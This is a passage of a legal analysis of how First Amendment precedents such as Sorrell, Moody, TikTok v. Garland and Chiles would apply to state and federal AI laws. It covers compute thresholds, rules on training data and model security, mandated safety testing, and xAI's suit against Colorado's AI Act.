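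In the Second Circuit's *Caronia* slip opinion (2012), the majority concluded that the government had prosecuted Caronia for his speech, rather than using his speech only as evidence of intent. Prosecutors had mentioned his off-label promotion more than 40 times in their closing arguments and had never told the jury to treat it as evidence of intent. The trial judge had also told jurors that drug company representatives may not promote unapproved uses.

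The majority then applied *Sorrell* and found the government's reading of the statute content-based, because salespeople could talk about approved uses but not off-label ones, and speaker-based, because doctors and academics could say exactly what Caronia had said. It held that a ban on off-label promotion would fail even the *Central Hudson* test, so it interpreted the statute as not prohibiting such promotion and threw out the conviction.

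The evidence of targeting was thinner in *Caronia* than in *Sorrell*. The majority borrowed Kennedy's phrase about the "express purpose and practical effect" of Vermont's law, but Vermont's legislature had written its purpose down. The federal drug statute does not expressly forbid off-label promotion, so the purpose the majority condemned came from officials' interpretation of it. However, Caronia faced criminal penalties, which the majority thought called for more careful review than Vermont's civil ones. The majority also quoted the statement that information is speech as part of *Sorrell*'s holding, although it did not need that statement, because a sales pitch is speech on any theory.

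The two decisions are compatible because the Second Circuit left open in *Caronia* whether prosecutors may use promotion as evidence of a drug's intended use. Suppose a state requires extra testing for any AI model that its developer markets for diagnosing disease. Under *Nicopure*, the state could use the developer's claims to decide which models the rule covers. *Caronia* would become a problem if the state punished the developer for telling doctors about a way they could lawfully use the model.

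### Salary questions

In 2017 Philadelphia tried to narrow the pay gap between men and women with two rules. Employers could not ask job applicants about their past pay, and they could not rely on it in setting a new salary unless the applicant had volunteered it. A lawyer for a women's rights group had told the city council that if a new employer bases a woman's starting salary on a previous one that was too low, and then gives everyone the same percentage raise, she never catches up.

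The local Chamber of Commerce sued, and the Third Circuit treated the two rules differently in *Greater Philadelphia Chamber of Commerce v. City of Philadelphia* (2020). It held that the First Amendment did not protect relying on an applicant's past pay, because that is not speech. The court did consider asking about past pay to be speech, even though the city's real concern was what employers did with the answer. It also declined to treat the question as speech related to illegal activity, which the First Amendment would not have protected.

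The city still won, because the court considered the question commercial speech and applied the Central Hudson test. The trial judge had used the same test but found the city's evidence too weak. The Third Circuit thought he had asked for too much, because the city only had to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not prove that its ban would work. The city's evidence included testimony before the council and a statement from an expert who had reviewed thousands of studies. The expert gave that statement only after the Chamber sued, so a legislature can apparently fill some gaps in its evidence later.

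Drug companies used the Vermont records to talk to doctors, while a Philadelphia employer used past pay to set a wage. This distinction between using information to speak and using it to make a decision would also help a state concerned about landlords screening tenants with AI. Forbidding landlords to rely on a model's score would not raise much of a free speech issue, but the state would need evidence to justify a ban on asking for the score.

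### Reed and City of Austin

*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* gave the first sign on Kennedy's list much more weight. Outside commercial speech, a law that names a topic in its text now ordinarily faces strict scrutiny. *Reed* also said that a law that sorts speech by its function or purpose can be treated the same way. A neutrally worded law still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say, or adopted it because it disagreed with what they say. Legislative findings that express such disagreement can therefore lead a court to strike down a law that names no topic.

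The Supreme Court pulled back somewhat in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses put up digital signs on their own premises but did not let billboard companies digitize signs advertising something elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit had concluded that the rules were content-based because an official has to read a sign to know which rule applies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, disagreed because the sign's message mattered only for determining whether what it advertised was at the same location. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Austin had acted from a bad motive.

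*City of Austin* helps a state defend a law even if inspectors must look inside a dataset to see whether it applies, such as by checking whether the files came from users in that state. It helps much less with a law covering datasets about pathogens, because inspectors would then be checking the data's subject matter.

### TikTok and the data-collection rationale

In 2024, Congress made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless the app was separated from Chinese control. TikTok and some of its users sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

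In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court only assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law regulating who controlled TikTok. Justice Sotomayor, concurring, thought the law obviously raised a First Amendment question because TikTok curates videos. The Court admitted that it had never set out a clear test for laws that regulate something other than expression but fall disproportionately on people who speak, so practical effect remains the least settled of the four signs that a law is aimed at speech.

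The act named TikTok but no topic, and the company could not have avoided the law by showing different videos. Congress wanted to stop China from collecting sensitive data about 170 million American users, a reason the Court called "decidedly content agnostic." The justices therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny.

The law upheld in TikTok v. Garland named one company, so it clearly distinguished between speakers. The Court explained that such distinctions call for strict scrutiny only when they reflect a preference about content. Otherwise, the government may treat a speaker differently because of some "special characteristic." In TikTok's case, a foreign adversary could use its control of the app to gather data on an enormous scale.

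Congress also feared that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app, a reason that was harder to call neutral. TikTok argued that this tainted the whole law, because Congress would not have passed it over data collection alone. The Court disagreed, noting that the House report had focused overwhelmingly on data collection and that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk it posed. The Court concluded that TikTok lost even under its own proposed test for laws with mixed motives, without deciding whether that test was the right one.

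Vermont's privacy argument failed because its law let almost everyone except marketers use the prescribing records. Congress's TikTok law at least fit its stated purpose, since separating the app from Chinese control would cut off the flow of data to China.

TikTok v. Garland is a weak basis for predictions. The Court ruled a week after hearing argument, stressed that its holding was narrow, and gave Congress deference on national security that a state legislature cannot count on. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral. He also rejected the fear of manipulation as a justification, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

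### What Chiles changed

The lower courts in *Chiles v. Salazar* applied rational basis review because they thought Colorado's law mainly regulated which treatments a counselor may provide. The Supreme Court ruled for the counselor in 2026. Gorsuch wrote that the lower courts had asked the wrong question, because a law that mostly regulates conduct can still regulate speech in a particular case.

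His main example was *Cohen v. California* (1971). California had charged a man with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with a profane anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. People often commit that offense by brawling, but he had only displayed words. Likewise, because the First Amendment "is no word game," calling the counselor's talk a treatment did not turn it into conduct.

Colorado's law also discriminated by viewpoint. The counselor could support a client who was going through a gender transition, but could not help one who wanted to avoid transitioning. Gorsuch wrote that governments must nearly always refrain from this kind of discrimination. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter review, rather than striking the law down itself.

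*Chiles* supports the result in *Caronia*. Gorsuch noted that the counselor's clients could lawfully take the steps she wanted to discuss with them, so her speech had no close connection to a crime. The off-label prescribing promoted in *Caronia* is also lawful. *Chiles* does not threaten the ban on free e-cigarettes or Philadelphia's ban on relying on past pay, because a person can break either rule without saying anything.

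*SCOTUS to Colorado*, by the trade group NetChoice, draws the broad lesson for the internet that governments cannot escape the First Amendment by relabeling speech as conduct. That is a fair summary, but a counselor who only talks is an unusually easy case, whereas an AI company also stores files, runs chips and sells a service. Gorsuch told judges to look at the case before them, so a state could lose when it applies a law to a company's published report but win when it applies the same law to the company's servers.

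Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence may matter more for AI safety laws. Kagan agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint, but thought that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would be a harder case. Rules about medical care often have to refer to what doctors say. She wrote that the Court has often relaxed its review when there is no realistic risk that a government is suppressing ideas, as it did for a trademark rule in 2024. This reasoning would help a state defend an AI safety law, which usually has to name a danger, such as biological weapons. But only Sotomayor joined the concurrence, and Gorsuch restated strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws.

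Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have upheld the use of rational basis review. In her view, Colorado was regulating a medical treatment that happened to consist of words, much as states do when they require doctors to explain the risks of an operation. Her approach would make AI regulations easier to uphold, but the other eight justices rejected it.

### A size threshold, step by step

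The following law is invented. A state starts with the basic duty and later considers the two additions:

- Basic duty: before releasing a model, a developer must test whether it can break into computer networks. The duty applies only if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the company had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.
- Exemption: the duty does not apply to models built to produce educational or scholarly material.
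- Finding: the legislature finds that the largest chatbots give biased answers to political questions.

The state would first argue that testing a product is conduct. If the judge agreed, the law would get rational basis review, and the thresholds would need only a plausible reason, as the exception for chewing tobacco did in *Nicopure*. The four signs would matter if the judge decided that the duty burdens speech.

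The computation threshold is neutral on its face. It is 10^26 operations whether a model is trained on poetry or chemistry papers, and a developer cannot avoid the duty by changing what its chatbot says about politics. The developer's best reply is that it needs computation as a newspaper needs ink, and that Minnesota's tax on paper and ink was unconstitutional even though it mentioned no topic.

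To justify singling out computation, the state needs to identify a special characteristic that sets it apart. A plausible one is that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, including models that are better at breaking into networks, whereas using more ink does not make a newspaper more dangerous. The state should put evidence for this in the record, and the argument would weaken if developers learned to build equally capable models with much less computation.

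The revenue threshold is harder to explain, because a company's income is a poor guide to what its model can do. A start-up could release an equally capable model and be exempt. The state's reason would be that large companies can afford the tests. That reason does not suggest a preference about content, so it should not lead to strict scrutiny. The threshold may raise doubts about how serious the state is, but in *TikTok* the justices said that a government need not address every part of a problem at once. Exempting small companies also burdens less speech, which intermediate scrutiny encourages.

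The developer has a better textual argument against the duty itself, because the duty names a subject, computer break-ins. The state would answer that the test measures what a product can do and does not suppress any idea. Justice Kagan would probably find this answer persuasive, but a judge who reads *Reed* strictly might not.

The basic law makes no exceptions based on purpose and contains no hostile finding. It might apply to only half a dozen companies, but a federal law that named only one company was upheld. The state's law would be more suspect if the state had no technical reason for its thresholds and had set them to cover only one company, whose chatbot the governor had been criticizing. Otherwise, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and the state would have a good chance of winning.

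The exemption changes the answer considerably, because two companies could now train equally large and capable models, and the one whose model writes textbooks would not have to test it. The exemption sorts models by the purpose of the speech they produce, and closely resembles Vermont's exception for educational messages. It also undermines the safety rationale, since a model that writes textbooks might be just as good at breaking into networks as one that must be tested.

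The state could not rely on *TikTok* to defend the exemption. The act in that case excluded apps for product and travel reviews, but the justices did not have to decide whether the exclusion was content-based, because it did not affect the provision that named TikTok. Here the exemption helps determine who must test, so any developer subject to that duty can object to it. The state would do better to exempt models based on what they cannot do. For example, an exemption for models that can only steer warehouse robots would not depend on anyone's message.

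The finding about political bias is more damaging, even without the exemption. It suggests that the state burdened these companies because it disliked their chatbots' answers, which would make a neutrally worded law content-based under *Reed*. If the state also specified in its findings which way the answers leaned, the developer could argue viewpoint discrimination, as xAI has against California's law on training data.

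The state could still use the argument that worked for Congress, that it would have passed the law for security reasons alone. That might succeed if the record contained months of hearings about break-ins and one stray sentence about bias. It would be much harder if the bias finding came first and the record contained little about security, particularly because the tests have nothing to do with political answers.

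A legislative finding about bias does not always show that a law is aimed at speech. If the legislature had written that employers were using AI models to reject qualified women, it would have been describing discrimination in hiring, which states may forbid. A duty to test hiring tools for that problem would target the same kind of conduct as the ban on race-based hiring in Kennedy's example.

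## Duties that govern how models are trained

Training a model produces new numbers, calculated from material that someone chose. If "creation" in Kennedy's sentence covers that process, almost any law about how developers train models restricts speech, and a state needs evidence to defend it. No court appears to have decided the point. xAI argued that training is expressive in a lawsuit in federal court in Colorado, but it did not base that argument on *Sorrell*.

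### From training data to speech

The argument for protection has four steps, all of which appear in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

1. The developer selects data. Staff decide which sources go into the training set and which stay out.
2. The developer sets objectives. During fine-tuning, people write or approve ideal answers to sample questions and draw up rubrics for ranking the model's attempts.
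3. These choices shape what the finished model tells people.
4. The answers inform the people who read them, and those people have a First Amendment right to receive information.

xAI illustrates the third step with basketball. Suppose a model has learned to associate Nikola Jokić with basketball at a strength of 0.6 and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander at 0.3, so it names Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City, where Gilgeous-Alexander plays, could fine-tune the model on selected data until his figure rises to 0.9 and the answer changes. Real models spread such associations over a great many weights, but developers can certainly change a model's answers this way.

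xAI cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) for the fourth step. Federal law had made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because it violated the First Amendment rights of the American who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign authors had none. On this view, it doesn't matter that a chatbot has no First Amendment rights.

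Under this argument, if a state may not dictate a model's answers, it also may not dictate them by controlling how the model is trained. Appeals judges have reasoned similarly about recording the police and collecting environmental data.

These steps show only that training affects speech, not that it is speech. Kennedy's ink comparison fits training better than his statement about creating information does. The ink comparison would protect a developer when a state restricts training because of what the finished model will say, but it would not make every rule about training a restriction on speech.

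The argument is also stronger for some stages of training than for others. xAI explains that developers want varied, high-quality data for the first round because models trained on narrow data perform poorly. That resembles an engineer's reason for choosing materials. Deciding how blunt a chatbot should be about politics, or how it should answer a question about climate change and wildfires, is much closer to an editor's work.

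### xAI's case against Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers of these systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability. They also had to disclose how they managed the risk. Each violation could cost $20,000. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was to take effect.

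xAI's complaint relies on *Moody* and never cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. The only *Sorrell* case it cites is an older dispute over product labels, named after the same Vermont attorney general. xAI argues that social media companies speak when they write algorithms to curate posts, so AI companies speak when they design, train and fine-tune a model. It makes the same comparison with video games and search engines.

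*Moody* is probably a better basis than *Sorrell* for xAI's case against Colorado. *Sorrell*'s statement that information is speech might persuade a judge that the First Amendment applies, but Clearview persuaded a court of that and still lost. Under *Moody*, xAI can claim a message of its own and argue that Colorado was forcing it to change that message. A law that forces such a change usually faces strict scrutiny.

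The relevant part of *Moody* has the same weakness as Kennedy's sentence, because the Supreme Court could have sent the case back without saying that curating a feed is expression. Barthold (2026) concedes this in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom that takes a position close to xAI's, but he replies that a majority of the justices gave the explanation on purpose, to guide the lower courts. His reply is fair, and the explanation is also far more developed than Kennedy's single sentence.

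xAI claims more than it needs to, though. It calls every choice it makes in developing Grok an expressive act, which would presumably include how it schedules its chips. Some of its evidence is weak as well. A blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Grok said to drive and the other three said to walk, which xAI attributes to "some form of eco-bias." A simpler explanation is that the other models failed to notice that the car had to come along, in which case the answers show a difference in ability and not in editorial outlook.

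Grok's published system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every query, are better evidence. In them, xAI tells Grok not to shy away from making politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. This is plainly an editorial policy, but xAI can write such an instruction without training a model.

xAI also says that every way of complying with Colorado's law would mean altering the training data, the model's architecture or the fine-tuning. Yet the same complaint mentions researchers who reduce bias by changing the system prompt, and it describes filters that check a model's answers before the user sees them. Contracts might have helped too, because the duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses." xAI's consumer terms already prohibit using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about people, although its terms for business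 customers do not.

xAI has a better argument about the burden of complying. It builds its consumer chatbot and business products on the same model, so retraining Grok to satisfy a lender's regulator could change the answers everyone else gets.

### Repeal before a ruling

The federal government joined xAI's side on April 24 with a claim that does not depend on training being speech. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

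Colorado then agreed to pause enforcement. An April 27 order, listed on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from investigating or pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers any replacement law the legislature passed in the same session.

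The legislature passed one within weeks, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the original law "with reservations," signed the repeal on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). From January 1, 2027, a developer that sells a system for making important decisions about people must give the businesses that use it several pieces of information:

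- the system's intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it

The developer must also keep records for at least three years. The section on developers imposes no duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination and sets no rules for how xAI trains Grok. The act also excludes chatbots that answer questions if nobody markets or intends them for these decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. Grok's consumer version might qualify for this exclusion, but xAI says some business customers already use Grok for such decisions.

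xAI has not dropped the case. It must ask for an injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the attorney general proposed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. Business groups used the hearing to ask for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. As of November 16, the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of xAI's constitutional claims. Weiser's successor will inherit the defense. Jena Griswold won the election for attorney general in November, as Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports.

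The repeal makes this case less likely to settle whether training is speech. xAI can still object to the documents the new law requires, but that dispute would mainly be about compelled disclosure. The old law remains a political target. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July singled it out even though Colorado had repealed it.

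### How far Moody reaches

The platforms in *Moody* used written standards to choose among other people's posts and showed users the result. A training set is different because users never see it. They see new text that the model generates and that nobody at the company has read.

Barthold answers that a model tends to reproduce the mix of viewpoints in its training data, so choosing the data is an editorial decision. He notes that Chinese developers train models on material vetted by the Communist Party. He also cites Google's Gemini, which drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. The public blamed Google, which quickly changed the system. Barthold asks why anyone would have cared if the pictures expressed nothing. The episode shows that a company can build a viewpoint into a model, but not that the company is speaking through every answer.

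In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. She didn't answer the question, but Judge Anne Conway relied on it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

In *Garcia*, a teenager killed himself after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company, which asked a federal trial court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Conway refused, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and she did not hold that a chatbot's output can never be speech. The case later settled, so no appeals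 court reviewed her reasoning.

Barthold thinks Conway was wrong to look for a human choice behind the output. Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. The organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade won at the Supreme Court in *Hurley* (1995) although they let almost anyone march. These examples are good arguments against requiring a speaker to choose every word, but they are less convincing as descriptions of a chatbot, because Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it and people wrote the library's books.

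Barthold would extend protection to any expressive product with a human choice "somewhere along the chain." The Supreme Court has not gone that far. In *Moody*, it did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online and apply no content standards of their own. A chatbot that its developer has tuned for political candor looks more like the feeds the Court protected. A model that predicts how proteins fold looks much less like them.

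Barthold's main argument avoids this problem by relying on readers' rights, which don't depend on who wrote the text and so could protect a chatbot's answers even if the developer expressed nothing. He cites *Sorrell* only for its remark that facts are the starting point for much valuable speech. But almost any rule that makes training more expensive could leave readers with fewer or worse answers, and in *Zemel* the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against the ban on travel to Cuba.

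Barthold accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's "data practices, cybersecurity, energy usage, whatever," as long as it doesn't regulate what the chatbot says. So even a strong supporter of speech protection for AI does not think every rule about development restricts speech. But he also writes that a state may not dictate what information goes into a model, which is hard to reconcile with letting the state regulate data practices.

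xAI has also sued over outputs. In July 2026, it challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The judge refused in September to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, but an appeals court could also decide the case on those grounds without saying much about speech.

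### Why training might not be speech

The first argument against protection is that weights are functional. They are numbers whose purpose is to make a computer behave in a certain way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that unlocked DVDs so that people could copy them, the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech. But it applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on distributing the program because the ban was aimed at what the code did. Some uses of Grok are similarly functional. xAI says that its products help financial companies automate the process that determines whether customers get refunds, and a refund decision has little in common with typical protected speech, such as a newspaper article.

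Opponents can also point out that a training run communicates with no one, but that doesn't settle whether restricting it restricts speech. A law against drafting novels would restrict speech, even though a novelist working on a draft isn't communicating with anyone either. However, the draft already contains what the novelist wants to say, while a model halfway through its first round of training contains no particular statement that its developer wants to make. This difference shrinks when the developer fine-tunes the model to give particular answers.

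Finally, a state could argue that a safety rule targets what a system can do rather than information. This argument is persuasive for a rule about models that break into computer networks, because such a model acts on other people's machines. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, where the dangerous ability may consist entirely of telling someone what to do. A state that restricts that ability would do better to admit that it is restricting information and justify doing so.

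Legal scholars have mostly argued about whether AI outputs are protected speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson were inclined to protect them, partly because of developers' rights but mainly because of users' rights. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reasoning that building a system that can say almost anything does not communicate any particular idea. That reasoning applies even more strongly to training, which happens before any output exists. It is weakest where a developer trains a model to take a position.

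John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn go further in a 2026 essay, *The Post-human First Amendment*. According to Barthold, they argue that free speech is a natural right of human beings, and they want the Supreme Court to reconsider whether business corporations have it. Barthold objects that denying corporations this right would leave Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* unprotected. The essay would do little to help a state defend a law today, because trial judges have to follow the precedents that Ehrett and Littlejohn want to overturn. Salib's argument does not need such a large change.

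### Securing a large training run

A court that cannot classify training as a whole can still work out how the First Amendment applies to a particular rule. The rules discussed below are hypothetical, although some resemble real laws or proposals.

Suppose a state requires developers whose training runs exceed a certain size to encrypt the model's weights, limit which employees can copy them, and guard the data center. The First Amendment probably doesn't apply, because the rule is the same whatever the model learns and the developer can still train and release any model it likes. A judge would probably treat the rule as a regulation of conduct, as the D.C. Circuit did with a ban on free e-cigarette samples, and apply rational basis review.

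The developer could compare the cost of these security precautions to Minnesota's tax on paper and ink. The state would answer that the largest training runs tend to produce the models most worth stealing. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the state should win if it has reasonable evidence that thieves are interested in model weights and that the precautions would slow them down.

A carelessly drafted security rule could still create a free speech problem. Limiting who can copy a file is a security measure, but forbidding employees to discuss flaws in their company's security would restrict speech because of its subject.

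### Banning hazardous biological data

Suppose a state law lists laboratory measurements that show which genetic changes make a virus more contagious, and forbids developers to train models on them. It is harder to say whether the First Amendment applies to this law. The state would say that training is a use of data, not speech, and would cite the Third Circuit's ruling that an employer's reliance on past pay is not speech. The developer would reply that it is using the data to build something that answers questions, so it resembles the drug companies in *Sorrell* more than an employer setting a salary. A judge could reasonably accept either comparison.

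If the First Amendment applies, the law is clearly vulnerable because it singles out a subject. The state's best answer comes from Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles*, which would relax review when there is no realistic risk that the government is suppressing ideas. A legislature is very unlikely to ban these measurements to suppress a view about viruses.

An exception for vaccine education could undermine that answer by making the law resemble the Vermont law struck down in Sorrell. An exception for any laboratory that meets strict security standards would be legally safer.

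A judge might apply intermediate or strict scrutiny, depending largely on whether Kagan's view prevails. Few interests are more compelling than preventing an epidemic, so the parties would dispute whether the ban works. The state would need evidence that models trained without the measurements are less useful to an attacker. The developer would suggest filtering the model's answers instead. The state could reply that a filter does little once someone has stolen the weights.

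A ban on a short list of measurements might survive even strict scrutiny. One that covered virology textbooks would probably fail, because it would keep ordinary scientific knowledge out of every chatbot. Congress would have an advantage over a state in defending a ban, because courts defer to the federal government on national security.

### Blocking a risky training run

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 giving the government the power to block risky training. Suppose Congress lets an agency stop a training run if tests of earlier models suggest that the next one could carry out serious cyberattacks.

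If training is conduct, the power to block it resembles the power to refuse a permit for a chemical plant, and it would get rational basis review. If training is speech, that power starts to look like a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens and which courts distrust even more than punishment afterward. The burden is also heavy, since the model might never exist.

However, a heavy burden does not always lead to strict scrutiny. The law in *TikTok* threatened to shut down an app, but the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny because Congress's concern about data had nothing to do with content. The agency could make a similar argument if it looked only at a model's ability to attack computers.

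The greater danger is giving officials too much discretion. If Congress left "risky" undefined, an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could block its next training run as too dangerous. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in public parks, the Supreme Court said that even a content-neutral permit system needs adequate standards and must let courts review the decisions. Congress should specify which abilities justify blocking a training run and what evidence the agency needs, and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court.

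Evidence would be the hardest part, because the agency would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. Tests on smaller or partly trained versions would help, and so would ending the block once the developer shows that it has adequate safeguards. Ending the block at that point would also burden less speech. With these limits, the power would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny.

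### Retraining away discriminatory outputs

Suppose a state requires a developer to retrain any model whose answers disadvantage a protected group, and to keep retraining it until the disparity disappears. This rule is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a security requirement, a ban on hazardous data or even a power to block training, because the model's answers trigger the duty and the developer can comply only by changing them. An agency that blocks a dangerous training run may do more damage to the developer's business, but it does not dictate what answers the model gives.

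*Moody* is the most useful case for a developer here, because in it the Supreme Court said that a state may not change private speech to achieve what the state considers a better balance of views. If a judge thinks the state is doing that, the state can't defend the law with better evidence, because the goal itself is improper. Barthold makes a similar objection to laws that impose a "duty of care" on AI services, and he calls that duty a duty to censor.

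People also disagree about what counts as discrimination, which invites a claim of viewpoint discrimination. Colorado's old law exempted systems used to expand a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argued that the state was approving the disparities it liked and condemning the rest. That overstates the exemption, which covered widening a pool but not choosing among the people in it. Deciding where to look for applicants is also conduct rather than speech. Still, the exemption depended on a purpose the state favored, as Vermont's exceptions did, and a judge would probably examine it closely after *Chiles*.

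The state's best defense is that some outputs work as decisions. When a lender uses a model to score applicants, the score helps determine who gets a loan, and a state can forbid lenders to discriminate whether they use software or a paper form. Barthold accepts that a state could ban using a language model for racially discriminatory hiring, though he notes this is already illegal. Colorado's duty of care applied only to systems used in important decisions, and only to "unlawful" disparities, so it was easier to defend than xAI's complaint suggests.

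This defense is much stronger for a tool that only scores applicants than for a general chatbot like Grok, which may summarize résumés for one customer and argue about affirmative action with another. If retraining Grok for the first task changes its answers in the second, the state has altered political speech while trying to regulate hiring. xAI would have to show that this happens, and the state could suggest that the company fine-tune a separate version for employers.

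A judge might therefore apply rational basis review or intermediate scrutiny to the duty when it covers a scoring tool, but strict scrutiny when it covers a general chatbot. The state would probably lose under strict scrutiny, because it could instead enforce existing civil rights laws against the employer or lender, or forbid employers to rely on tools that produce unlawful disparities. Such a ban would give developers a commercial reason to fix their models but let them choose whether to retrain them, add a filter or stop selling them for hiring.

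## Duties to test models and record the results, and bans on publishing them

Developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it, so a state that wants to keep dangerous models off the market will probably require tests. In *Sorrell*, Vermont stopped companies from passing on information that already existed, whereas a testing duty makes a company produce information it might prefer not to have.

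### Four acts in one duty

Suppose a state requires developers to find out, before releasing a large model, whether it helps people without scientific training plan the production of a listed virus. A developer recruits 100 volunteers and gives them written planning tasks. Half can use the model, and half can use only a search engine. To comply with the law, the developer must do four things:

1. Run the test.
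2. Record the result, which is that volunteers with the model scored 41 points out of 100 on average and the others scored 33.
3. Judge whether those eight extra points amount to a "material risk" of mass casualties, and explain why.
4. Send the scores and the explanation to a state agency.

The word "creation" in Kennedy's statement that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" is the only part of *Sorrell* that helps a developer object to running a required test. Running the test creates scores that didn't exist before, but neither *Sorrell* nor the cases it cited decided whether producing a measurement is speech. The state would argue that running the test is conduct, like crash-testing a car, and a court would probably apply rational basis review.

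Recording the scores is easier to describe as speech than running the test, because it involves writing something down. If the state argued that bare numbers are not speech, the developer could cite *Sorrell* in response. But *Sorrell* would help only a little, because *Zauderer* had already applied First Amendment review to compelled statements of fact in 1985. The state also has an obvious reason to require a record, since an inspector couldn't otherwise tell whether the developer had run the test.

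The developer has a much stronger objection to the requirement that it judge the risk, and that objection doesn't depend on *Sorrell*. In 1943 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made schoolchildren salute the flag, because a government may not force people to profess beliefs. The testing law forces the developer to reach a conclusion about the risk and state it, although it doesn't dictate what that conclusion must be.

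*Sorrell* adds little to a dispute over whether a developer must send the report to an agency, because Vermont's law restricted disclosure rather than requiring it. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) would help the developer more, because the Supreme Court there applied exacting scrutiny to a requirement that charities confidentially report their major donors to the state.

### A right not to create information

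A developer could argue that if creating information is speech, then perhaps the First Amendment right not to speak includes a right not to create information. The right not to speak is well established. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), for example, the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had covered up the state motto on his license plate.

But the reasons for protecting the creation of information don't support a right to refuse to create it. In *Alvarez*, the ACLU needed to record the police in order to publish the recordings. A developer that has to run a test can still say everything it wants to say. The test also doesn't force the developer to express a message, as the motto forced the driver to. Bambauer's approach leads to the same result, because she would ask whether the state is interfering with the creation of knowledge, and here the state is adding to it.

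The argument would also apply to far too many laws. The law requires drug companies to run clinical trials and factories to measure their chimney emissions. If every duty to create information required First Amendment review, governments would need evidence to defend all of these rules, which is the result Breyer feared.

Some testing duties would still raise a problem. Suppose a governor who dislikes a newspaper gets a law passed that requires the paper to commission a yearly study of its own errors. The paper would have to pay for the study because of what it prints, even though the law wouldn't force it to print anything. A developer could make a similar objection to a law that requires political bias tests only for chatbots whose answers have annoyed legislators. *Sorrell* supports that objection because the law would single out disfavored speakers. The developer could win on that ground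 without establishing a general right not to create information.

### California's reports on harm to children

The Ninth Circuit came closer to recognizing such a right in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). The case was an appeal from Judge Freeman's 2023 order blocking California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act required online businesses to write a report, called a Data Protection Impact Assessment, on every service that children were likely to use. Each report had to address up to eight questions, including whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content," whether its algorithms could harm them, and whether it used features designed to keep them online longer.

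The company then had to document any risk of "material detriment to children" and write a timed plan to reduce or eliminate it before children could use the service. The state attorney general could demand copies. Intentional violations of the act carried penalties of up to $7,500 per child.

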